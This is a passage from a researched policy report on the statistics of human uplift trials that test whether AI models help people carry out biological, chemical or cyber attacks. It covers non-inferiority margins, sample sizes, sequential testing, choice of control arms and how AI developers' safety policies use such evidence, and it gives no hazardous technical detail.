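The clot-dissolving drug reteplase is one of the FDA's examples. Earlier trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the margin, or the largest acceptable increase in deaths compared with streptokinase, was 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

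The FDA excluded safety trials from this guidance. The first step doesn't apply to them because they have no established benefit to preserve, so a safety margin depends entirely on how much harm people will accept. The FDA gave no derivation for 1.8 or 1.3 in its 2008 guidance, although most of its advisers had considered an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. Anthropic did not publish a derivation for its limit of 2.8 either, but its choice received less outside scrutiny than the FDA's, which followed a two-day public meeting.

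Whoever sets a margin also has to choose whether to express it as a ratio or a difference. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* warns that a margin expressed as a difference becomes too easy to meet when fewer events occur than expected. Recalculating margins from the actual event rates changed the outcome of one in four trials. The article suggests using both kinds of margin.

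The 153-person laboratory trial shows how this could happen in an uplift study. Active Site expected 18.8% of its control arm to complete the core tasks. A margin of 10 percentage points would have allowed AI to raise that to 28.8%, about 1.5 times the expected rate. But only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, so the same margin would have allowed an increase to 16.6%, about 2.5 times the control rate. The upper end of the interval for the difference was 6.9 points, so the trial would have passed, even though a gain of that size would have more than doubled the success rate.

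### Could the trial have detected a difference?

Errors from running a trial carelessly tend to hide any difference between the arms. This makes a treatment more likely to fail an ordinary trial but more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. The FDA therefore wants evidence of assay sensitivity, which means that the non-inferiority trial could have detected a difference of a specified size if one existed.

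Medical trials lose this ability when patients stop taking their assigned drug or start taking one similar to the other arm's. Hirshberg and Katz cite a trial of fenofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, in 9,795 people with diabetes. About a tenth of each arm stopped taking their pills, and 17% of the placebo arm started other treatments for blood fats, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate arm. This may have been part of the reason the trial didn't show a benefit, and in a safety trial the same behaviour could have hidden a harm.

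The same thing can happen in an uplift trial when people in the assisted arm ignore the AI or people in the control arm secretly use it. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 28% with it, a true ratio of 2.8. If a fifth of each arm does the opposite of what it was assigned, the success rates become 13.6% in the control arm and 24.4% in the assisted arm. The measured ratio falls to 1.8, and a model exactly at the limit would pass a large enough trial.

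An easy task can also make a trial insensitive, because a high base rate caps the uplift ratio. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. A developer that used cell culture as the primary endpoint and 2.8 as the margin would clear any model. A task that is too hard for the time allowed causes a similar problem if the margin is a difference in success rates, because almost nobody succeeds in either arm.

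Researchers could test for assay sensitivity directly by adding a third arm that receives help known to work, such as an experienced tutor. If people with a tutor did no better than people with only the internet, the trial probably could not have detected useful help from an AI system either. The third arm would make the trial more expensive, but it could be small if a tutor's help has a large effect.

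### How many people a rule-out would need

For success rates *a* and *c* in the assisted and control arms, the number of people per arm needed to bring the upper limit below a margin *M* is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [(1 − *a*)/*a* + (1 − *c*)/*c*] / (ln *M* − ln(*a*/*c*))²

The denominator is the distance between the margin and the true ratio. Suppose the margin is 2.8 and the true ratio is 1.4, with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, so that *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 1.282. At a base rate of 20%, 28% of the assisted arm succeeds:

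*n* = 8.56 × (2.57 + 4.00) / 0.693² ≈ 117

At the laboratory trial's base rate of 6.6%, the term in brackets rises from 6.57 to 23.97, and *n* is about 427. The next table shows how strongly *n* also depends on the true ratio.

| True uplift ratio | People per arm at a 20% base rate | People per arm at a 6.6% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65 | 229 |
| 1.4 | 117 | 427 |
| 2.0 | 416 | 1,568 |

A developer can use a fairly small study to clear a model that provides no uplift, but a model that doubles the success rate is hard to clear even though it is below the margin. The one-sided 5% test is more lenient than the FDA's rule because it corresponds to the upper end of a 90% interval. With a 95% interval, the figures for a ratio of 1.4 rise to about 144 and 524.

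These numbers are much larger than the group sizes in Anthropic's trials, but not large by the standards of medicine. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At the same cost per person, a trial with 427 people in each arm would cost about $10.6 million, around 4% of the cost of a diabetes trial.

### Why 2.62 is not a clean rule-out

In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the uplift ratio ended at 2.62, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. This does not necessarily mean that the AI models of mid-2025 had passed a test like the FDA's.

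However, the result depends on which formula produces the interval. Active Site used the Koopman method, which suits small numbers of successes. A simpler method based on logarithms, also standard, puts the upper end at 2.83, and the trial fails. With only nine successes, the difference between two reasonable methods can be large enough to change the result. Researchers who plan a rule-out therefore need to specify both the margin and the formula in advance.

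Active Site had no reason to do so, because it designed a superiority trial, which tests whether AI helps. Comparing its interval with 2.8 means choosing the margin after seeing the data. The trial was also too small to rule out an effect of that size reliably. By the formula above, with a base rate of 6.6% and about 76 people per arm, it would have passed only about 40% of the time even if AI made no difference. It passed because the assisted arm happened to do slightly worse than the control arm.

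The trial could also easily have missed an effect close to the limit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to an uplift ratio of about 2.65 at this base rate, so the trial would have missed an effect of that size 27% of the time.

In the paper, 2.62 is also the upper end of the credible interval from the Bayesian model that pools all five tasks, and this interval is the basis for the paper's claim that the trial excludes effects above about 2.6. But that figure describes a single typical task, and an attacker would need to complete several. Over three independent tasks, even the model's central estimate of 1.42 compounds to almost 2.9.

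Active Site cautions against using the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because models and users' skills keep improving. It also notes that other software built around the models could make them more useful.

### When nobody succeeds

Some trials produce no successes at all, as when none of ten PhD biologists wrote a dangerous plan with Claude Mythos Preview. If each person's true chance of success is *p*, the chance that all *n* people fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

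upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten people, the limit is 26%, because if the true rate were any higher, all ten would fail less than 5% of the time. For larger groups, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

| People, none successful | Upper limit for the true success rate (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

This limit applies to the success rate with AI. It also limits the difference between the success rates with and without AI, because that difference cannot exceed the rate with AI, but it does not limit their ratio. If one person in a million succeeds without AI and 1% succeed with it, the uplift is ten-thousandfold, yet a trial with 25 people in each arm would probably record no successes.

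Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests in which a model receives many harmful prompts. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change someone's belief, rather than an upper limit. If a model gives harmful output on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the higher one at about 44%.

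If none of ten biologists succeeds, the result barely helps distinguish a true success rate of 5% from one of 2.5%. Common harms are much easier to detect. Kaur finds that for a harm with a rate of 1%, 299 prompts with no harmful result are enough to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%.

A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones can achieve more than extra prompts or participants. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that procedure is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts when the harm rate is 0.1%. A procedure that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence. Assay sensitivity is the same requirement, that a negative result counts as evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a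 positive one.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this reasoning to AI evaluation in general. They point out that developers can easily show that a model can do something, but rarely have rigorous evidence that it can't. They propose a one-sided test in which the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate. Applying it to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were based on too few trials to support the policy claims made with them.

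The paper's design has one arm because it concerns a success rate, not a comparison with people who lack AI. The design therefore suits absolute criteria better than uplift ratios.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once, including Bonferroni's. A developer doesn't need a correction if it clears a model only when every capability passes its own 5% test, because the chance of wrongly clearing a model with at least one dangerous capability is still no more than 5%. It does need one if it wants to make a separate claim about each capability and limit the chance that any of them is wrong. But requiring every test to pass reduces power. With ten independent tests at 90% power each, a safe model would pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

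Passing these tests provides little evidence about capabilities outside them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML) studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks.

### Testing in sequence

The ICML paper also proposes checking the evidence after every attempt and stopping once it is strong enough, a method called the sequential probability ratio test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

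Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of people succeed with a model's help, and expects the true rate to be 2%. After each person, it updates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the results if the rate is 2% / probability of the results if the rate is 10%

The ratio starts at 1. Each person who fails multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each person who succeeds multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. For a 5% chance of a false all-clear and 90% power, the developer clears the model when the ratio reaches 18 and stops without clearing it when the ratio falls to about 0.105. The developer therefore clears the model if the first 34 people all fail. Each success cancels out about 19 failures, and two successes among the first 13 people end the test without clearing the model.

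A fixed-size test would need 76 people and would clear the model if three or fewer succeeded. If the true success rate is 2%, the sequential test needs about 46 people on average, or about 40% fewer. Any one sequential test can still need more than 76 people, so the developer has to be prepared for that.

The method suits automated tests, where each attempt takes minutes. It is less useful for a study like Active Site's, in which everyone worked in the laboratory over the same eight weeks.

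### Interim looks and independent committees

Researchers running large medical trials usually check the results a few times instead of after every patient. Each interim look is another chance for a false positive. If they test at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%. They can keep it at 5% with an alpha-spending function, which divides the 5% between the looks in advance. With two equally spaced looks, they could test at about 2.9% each time. Hirshberg and Katz note that companies have to allow for the number of looks when they calculate the size of a trial.

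In an uplift trial aimed at a rule-out, a developer could keep checking the results until the upper end of the interval happens to fall below the margin. To limit the risk of a false all-clear, it needs to divide the 5% error rate among the looks at which it might clear the model. Looks at which it can only give up on clearing the model do not need a share, because stopping for that reason never produces a false all-clear. A developer can therefore end a trial early and apply safeguards without a statistical penalty.

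Diabetes trials also avoid the shortage of events that badly affected Active Site's trial, because they run until they have recorded a planned number. Active Site's assumptions implied about 45 successes, but its trial recorded only nine. An event-driven uplift trial would keep recruiting groups of participants until it reached the planned number of successes. Researchers could monitor the total without knowing which arm the successes came from, so they would have little opportunity to stop when the results suited them.

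Someone still has to see the results for each arm if the trial might stop early. In medicine, this is the job of an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the results in confidence and advises whether to continue. In its 2020 draft, the FDA asked diabetes companies to appoint one. In 2008, it had also asked for a different independent committee to decide whether each reported heart attack or stroke counted, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Similarly, three independent people decided who qualified for Active Site's per-protocol analysis without knowing which arm anyone was in.

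An AI developer has a particular reason to leave interim results to outsiders, because it usually has a release date in mind and would benefit from stopping the trial while the results look favorable. An outside committee could also stop a trial if people in the assisted arm were doing so well that continuing would teach them something dangerous. It would need members who understand both the hazard and the statistics, and an agreement before the trial on what result would make them stop it.

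## Design choices and weaknesses the trials share

The table lists the main trials roughly in order of publication. An asterisk marks an interval calculated from published figures, in some cases with an assumption about how widely scores varied. The last column names any decision on safeguards that the trial is known to have informed.

| Trial | People per arm (assisted / control) | Expertise | Control | Time per person | Endpoint | Estimate (95% interval) | Decision informed |
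|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning | 8 / 4 teams of three | Mixed | Internet | Up to 80 hours | Plan score, 1 to 9 | −0.22 points (−1.2 to 0.8)* | – |
| OpenAI | 25 / 25 experts, 25 / 25 students | PhD biologists, biology students | Internet | Up to 5 hours | Accuracy out of 10 | Experts +0.88, students +0.25, not significant | – |
| Meta | 62 people, each in both conditions | Half security experts, half novices | Search engine | 1 hour per condition | Attack phases completed | Novices +22%, experts −6%, not significant | – |
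| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8 to 10 / 8 to 10 | Not stated | Basic internet | Up to 2 days | Plan score | Ratio 2.53 (1.5 to 4.4)* | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 10 / 11 | PhD biologists | Internet | 16 hours over 4 days | Protocol score | Ratio 1.97 (1.5 to 2.5)* | Opus 4.5 judged below the higher threshold |
| Los Alamos | 5 / 5 | Novices | Internet | About 3 days | Laboratory procedure completed | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 | – |
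| Active Site | 77 / 76 | Novices | Internet, AI blocked | 39 four-hour sessions | Three laboratory tasks | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Probably Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 10 people in both conditions, 47 split | Novices | Web search without AI | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Accuracy | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | – |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 / 6 | PhD biologists | Internet | 16 hours over 3 days | Critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 with the model (2.7 to 5.9)* | Evidence on the threshold for known weapons |
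| RAND and UK AI Security Institute | 157 in total | Novices and people with technical experience | No AI | 8 hours | Easiest attack completed | Novices +18 points, others +5 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 20 / 20 | Penetration testers | No AI agent | 8 hours | Points for weaknesses found | Ratio 2.5, ahead in 18 of 20 pairs | – |

In every trial, the control arm was meant to work without the AI under test or any substitute for it. The designs otherwise have little in common. Meta gave people an hour in each condition, while Active Site gave them up to 156 hours. Some researchers reported ratios of scores and others odds ratios, differences in points or counts of failures, so nobody can average the results into one estimate of how much AI helps.

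The largest effects come from written work and from an agent that could attack a network by itself. The two trials of physical laboratory work found small or very uncertain effects. But the three trials from 2024, which found no significant effects, tested much weaker models than the rest, so the table doesn't show how much of the variation is due to progress in AI and how much to differences between tasks.

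Most of the trials that informed decisions were small. Anthropic's had 6 to 12 people per arm. The median trial in the table had 40 participants, compared with a median of 110 for the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Fewer than half of those 16 studies concerned misuse. With two equal arms, a trial of 40 people can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.9 standard deviations, and a trial of 110 can detect effects as small as about 0.5.

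### Problems that hide or distort uplift

Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies because published reports often leave out what went wrong. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company, so the interviews are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does in developers' own trials. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons, so any table of published trials is incomplete.

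Control participants who secretly use AI make uplift look smaller. One interviewee expected more cheating than in drug trials, where people in the control arm can rarely get hold of the drug. If a share *k* of the control arm uses AI and gains as much from it as the assisted arm does, then:

measured difference = (1 − *k*) × true difference

If 20% of the control arm uses AI, a true difference of 15 points shrinks to 12. Researchers who know this share, *k*, can correct for it by dividing the measured difference by 1 − *k*. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to using AI, so the correction would increase any difference by only about 6%. The correction would be larger if others had used AI without admitting it.

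Interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of a trial, when participants could admit without penalty to using AI and researchers could exclude their data. Excluding data can unbalance the arms, as it can in a per-protocol analysis. The correction described above avoids this by keeping everyone in the analysis. Prevention is better still, for example with restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules that stop the two arms from sharing what they learn. Bonuses for good performance motivate volunteers to try as hard as an attacker might, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

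An AI model can change during a trial without the researchers' knowledge. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems and consider only this one specific to language models. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Extra refusals make uplift look smaller. An upgrade makes the result harder to interpret. If AI adds 4 points during the first three-quarters of a trial and 12 points after an upgrade, the measured effect will be about 6 points, half the effect of the model that people can now use. The comparison between the arms is still fair if everyone in the assisted arm gets the upgrade at once, but the result doesn't describe any particular model.

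A developer can avoid this by freezing the version it tests, and outside researchers can ask the developer to guarantee them a fixed version. But a long trial may then end with a precise estimate for a model that few people still use.

Many participants also have little practice with AI, so trials usually show less uplift than a skilled user would get. One interviewee thought that a beginner might gain little from AI but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Developers need to know how well people will use a model over the years after its release, but a trial only measures how well they use it now.

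Uneven skill at using AI also adds noise. Suppose 9 of 18 participants are skilled, and researchers split the 18 at random into two arms of nine. About a third of the time, the assisted arm will get at least six of the skilled users or at most three. Researchers can prevent this with stratified randomisation, which divides each skill group as evenly as possible between the arms. They can also train everyone beforehand, as Active Site did, or pair participants with skilled model users, as Anthropic did.

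Participants know whether they have AI, which could bias the result in either direction. People with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, or relax because they expect the AI to do the work. People without it may become discouraged, which makes uplift look larger, or compete harder, which makes it look smaller. Paskov and colleagues leave it to researchers to decide whether such expectations are an error or part of realistic AI use. For a threat assessment, the estimate should include the effect of the assisted arm's confidence, since a real attacker with AI would have it too, but not the effect of the control arm's disappointment at being assigned to work without AI, which a real attacker would not have experienced.

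Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could also make the estimate too high or too low. An attacker may be more persistent and have months instead of days, which could raise the success rate both with and without AI. An attacker also has to avoid detection, and may hesitate to ask a commercial chatbot the most useful questions. Cost affects who takes part too. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

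Finally, a trial usually tests one route to an attack, while an attacker can choose the route on which AI helps most. If there are ten routes and AI helps with two, a trial of one route chosen at random will miss the uplift 80% of the time, however many people take part. Specialists can suggest the routes on which AI is most likely to help, but a trial that fixes the route in advance still can't measure how much the model would have helped in choosing it. Interviewees proposed that organisations share the cost of a library of standard tasks. This would cover more routes and make trials easier to compare, although tasks that became public might end up in the models' training data.

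Most of these problems make uplift look smaller than it would be for a determined attacker. They are therefore unlikely to explain a clear positive result, unless participants in the control arm gave up, but several of them together may produce a null result.

### The choice of control

The choice of control matters even in a perfectly run trial. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI assistants such as Copilot, so the comparison was never with unaided programming. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control (the comparison group within a trial) from a baseline (a reference point for comparing results across trials or over time).

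A report's stated baseline can differ from the control condition in its trial. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. But the six people in the control arm of its virology trial had only the internet as it was at the time of the trial. They could read research published since 2023, but they did not have the chatbots that already existed that year. The first difference raises the control score relative to the 2023 baseline and the second lowers it, and the trial cannot show which effect is larger.

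The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice matters. In every row, 20% of people succeed with the same new model.

| What the control arm has | Control success rate | Uplift ratio | Uplift difference | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2023 | 4% | 5.0 | 16 points | about 60 |
| Today's internet, AI blocked | 5% | 4.0 | 15 points | about 70 |
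| Best open-weight model | 10% | 2.0 | 10 points | about 200 |
| Existing public models | 16% | 1.25 | 4 points | about 1,400 |

If the developer applied the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used for Opus 4, this model would exceed it in the first two rows and fall below it in the other two.

Limiting the control arm to tools from 2023 suits a decision about a fixed capability threshold, because the baseline stays the same as models improve. This comparison shows how much easier AI as a whole has made the task, but it is also the hardest to run. Researchers can provide an old model, if one is still available, and restrict searches to older pages, but they can't recruit people who have learned nothing from AI since 2023.

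A control group that uses today's internet with AI blocked shows what the model adds for someone who has no other AI. This control is the easiest of the four to run and allows rough comparison with earlier trials. But it resembles real life less each year, as companies build AI into search engines and everyday software.

Existing public models are the right comparison for a decision about one release, because comparing against them measures what would change if the company launched the new model today. The control arm should use them with their safeguards on, since an attacker would have to get past those safeguards too. This design also solves much of the blinding problem, because every participant has a chatbot and researchers don't have to tell them which model is behind it.

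Many small increases can add up to a large one without causing alarm in any single trial, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of six releases raises success 1.3-fold over the one before, the total increase is 4.8-fold. A developer could estimate the total by multiplying the six measured ratios, but their errors would also accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio has a standard error of 0.3, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 1.1 to 20.

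When a trial compares a new model with public models, one company's careless release can also make the next look acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them conditional on what competitors do. Using rivals' models as the baseline would similarly make a model's measured uplift depend on what competitors have released.

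Anyone can download an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and no company can withdraw the copies, so open-weight models are the right comparison for deciding how much safeguards on a new model can achieve. In the table, perfect safeguards would reduce the success rate from 20% to 10%, not to 5%, because attackers could switch to the open-weight model. If that model improved until 19% succeeded with it, the uplift ratio would fall to about 1.05. Safeguards on the new model would then prevent very little, but the world would be more dangerous, so a low ratio on this comparison is not evidence of safety.

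One trial can compare several control arms with the same assisted arm. With three control arms, the most efficient design makes the assisted arm about 1.7 times as large as each of them. A developer that can run only one control arm should choose the one closest to the baseline in its policy. For Anthropic and OpenAI, whose baselines describe an earlier time, that is usually the arm with internet access but no AI. The developer should also state how the control arm differs from the baseline, so that readers don't confuse them.

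### What clinical checklists ask for

Medical researchers use standard checklists to make trials easier to judge. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what they should report about a finished randomised trial, and SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) lists what they should write down before a trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the 2020 versions for medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers should plan how they will handle model updates.

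Neither was designed for chatbots that change every few months, or for trials outside medicine. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, excludes human uplift studies, so they have no reporting standard of their own.

Anthropic's system cards give some of what CONSORT asks for. For the Mythos Preview virology trial, Anthropic gave the size of each arm, the time allowed, the criterion for a notable result and the structure of its 96-point rubric. But its accounts of uplift trials tend to omit other items:

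- how it assigned people to the arms
- whether graders knew which arm each piece of work came from
- how it chose the number of participants
- how many people started, left early and counted in the analysis
- the size of the uplift, with a confidence interval
- when it set the criterion, and whether it changed it later

Anthropic left out the most when it reported the chemical weapons trial for Mythos 5, for which it gave no scores. Its card for Mythos 5.1 gives 95% intervals for some automated tests, but for the human ratings it plots each expert's score as a separate dot instead. This works well when there are only a few experts, because readers can see exactly how much they disagreed. Anthropic could also plot each participant's score in an uplift trial.

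Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A list of 18 errors that would ruin a virus protocol would tell an attacker what to avoid, and an account of where the model helped most would show an attacker when to rely on it. Neither reason applies to the six items above. Active Site published its method of assignment, blinding, dropouts and intervals without giving instructions for anything dangerous.

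Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access for hazardous details, in which the public gets enough to interpret the result and vetted reviewers get the rest. An advisory board of specialists could decide what belongs in each tier. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends an outside assessor, who would be one such reviewer and would publish a conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports. That would be a large change from current practice, since the Future of Life Institute found no mention of a comparable independent review of dangerous-capability tests for any of the nine flagship models it examined.

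*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes three successive levels of openness, in which researchers disclose what they did, then share their materials, and then have someone independent verify both. For a weapons-related trial, a developer could use confidential review to get independent verification while limiting how widely it shares its materials. It could also prove when it set its criteria, without revealing them, by publishing a digital fingerprint of the analysis plan before the trial. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, so a reviewer could later check the plan against it. This would have settled whether Anthropic chose its limit of 1.8 critical failures before seeing the results for Mythos Preview.

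According to the Future of Life Institute, an Illinois law will require the large developers it covers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the auditor will see unredacted versions of what they publish under the law. But the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company whose framework allows a trial with six controls and no interval could run one and still pass.

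### Which developers run trials

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial. OpenAI and Meta had both published trials in 2024, so the survey evidently did not count trials of older models.

In its 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's tests of the model under review, Claude Opus 4.7, included no uplift trial, although its tests of Opus 4.6 had. The institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card, or for the flagship models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Google DeepMind ran no trial of its own for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had earlier cited preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial.

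The index understates recent activity. It examines one model per company, so it leaves out the April 2026 virology trial with Mythos Preview, and it predates the chemical trial with Mythos 5. It also does not cover Amazon, for which Gupta and colleagues ran their planning study. But trials with a control arm are still rare. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic listed uplift trials among its methods but described none with a control arm.

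One reason is cost, and another is that a trial at the lower threshold can no longer change many decisions. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already applied stronger biological safeguards to their flagship models. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers doesn't require uplift studies either, and mentions them only as one example of a suitable test.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, so it still needed evidence that the model had not reached it. Panoplia Laboratories ran the laboratory trial that Google DeepMind had cited, with support from the Frontier Model Forum. The trial compared novices using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with novices who had only the internet. This description matches Active Site's trial. If the two are the same, Google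 DeepMind's case rested partly on a trial of older models whose results could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

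## From an uncertain estimate to a decision on safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a policy that links dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. None specifies how large an uplift ratio is too large, or how certain the company must be that a model's ratio is below that level, so company leaders have to interpret each trial. A decision rule would limit their discretion by fixing in advance which results lead to stronger safeguards, but different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

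### How developers use uplift evidence

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a yes-or-no decision about each model. Unless the company could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it applied the next level of safeguards, as it did with Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the research institute GovAI, the company had originally also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

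Anthropic changed this approach partly because it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but its tests could not determine whether they had crossed it. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but the uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other developers and governments to act. A long laboratory trial it supported did not resolve the uncertainty, because the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

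The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision.

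Anthropic now states its main findings as levels of risk. For Claude Mythos Preview, it judged the catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low (with substantial uncertainty)". In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic adds that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It also considers it less important to determine exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

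That is reasonable, because a trial is useful only if it could change a decision. But outsiders will find a judgement of overall risk harder to check than a rule-out, because they can calculate whether an interval ends below 2.8 but not whether "very low" is correct. The policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A finding about biological weapons does not trigger a review, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on.

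OpenAI sets its lower biological threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. It first runs automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds". If its internal Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence, the group can then request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. A model with low automated scores may therefore never be tested in a human trial. The decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and company leaders can reject the group's recommendation.

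OpenAI has sometimes acted before it was sure that a model had reached a capability threshold. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how the company treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the top cybersecurity level. Less than four weeks later, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level.

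Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to treating safeguards as a question of expected loss. A model reaches the framework's main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, compared with a world without generative AI, it gives attackers with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google also sets "alert thresholds" so that it can react before a model reaches the main one. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the main threshold, the company may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

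Once a model has crossed the main threshold, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, what rival models can already do and how often similar misuse has occurred. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

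### Amazon's numerical rule

Amazon used a far more explicit rule in the planning study by Gupta and colleagues, in which 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The model counted as providing material uplift if the gain on at least one score was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who planned with AI from the start and for people who used AI to revise an unaided plan.

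Only radiological planning met the rule. Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of request involved, updated its content filter and tested again. The new version did not meet the rule.

This rule protects well against false alarms but poorly against missed uplift. In most of the four domains, about 45 people planned with AI from the start and about 90 planned without it. With groups of that size, the smallest effect a single test can reliably detect is about 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.7 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. Requiring two significant comparisons reduces power further. If each had 80% power and they were independent, both would be significant only 64% of the time.

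The minimum gain can also exclude effects that might matter. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale. That gain would fall short of Amazon's 10% requirement even if it were statistically significant.

The same lack of power makes the retest less reassuring, because it could find no significant uplift even if the new safeguards did nothing. To show that the safeguards worked, a developer needs an upper limit on the remaining uplift.

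### What makes a policy binding

Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now make parts of such policies mandatory.

- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. A developer can change its framework, but has to publish the new version and justify any material change.
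- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
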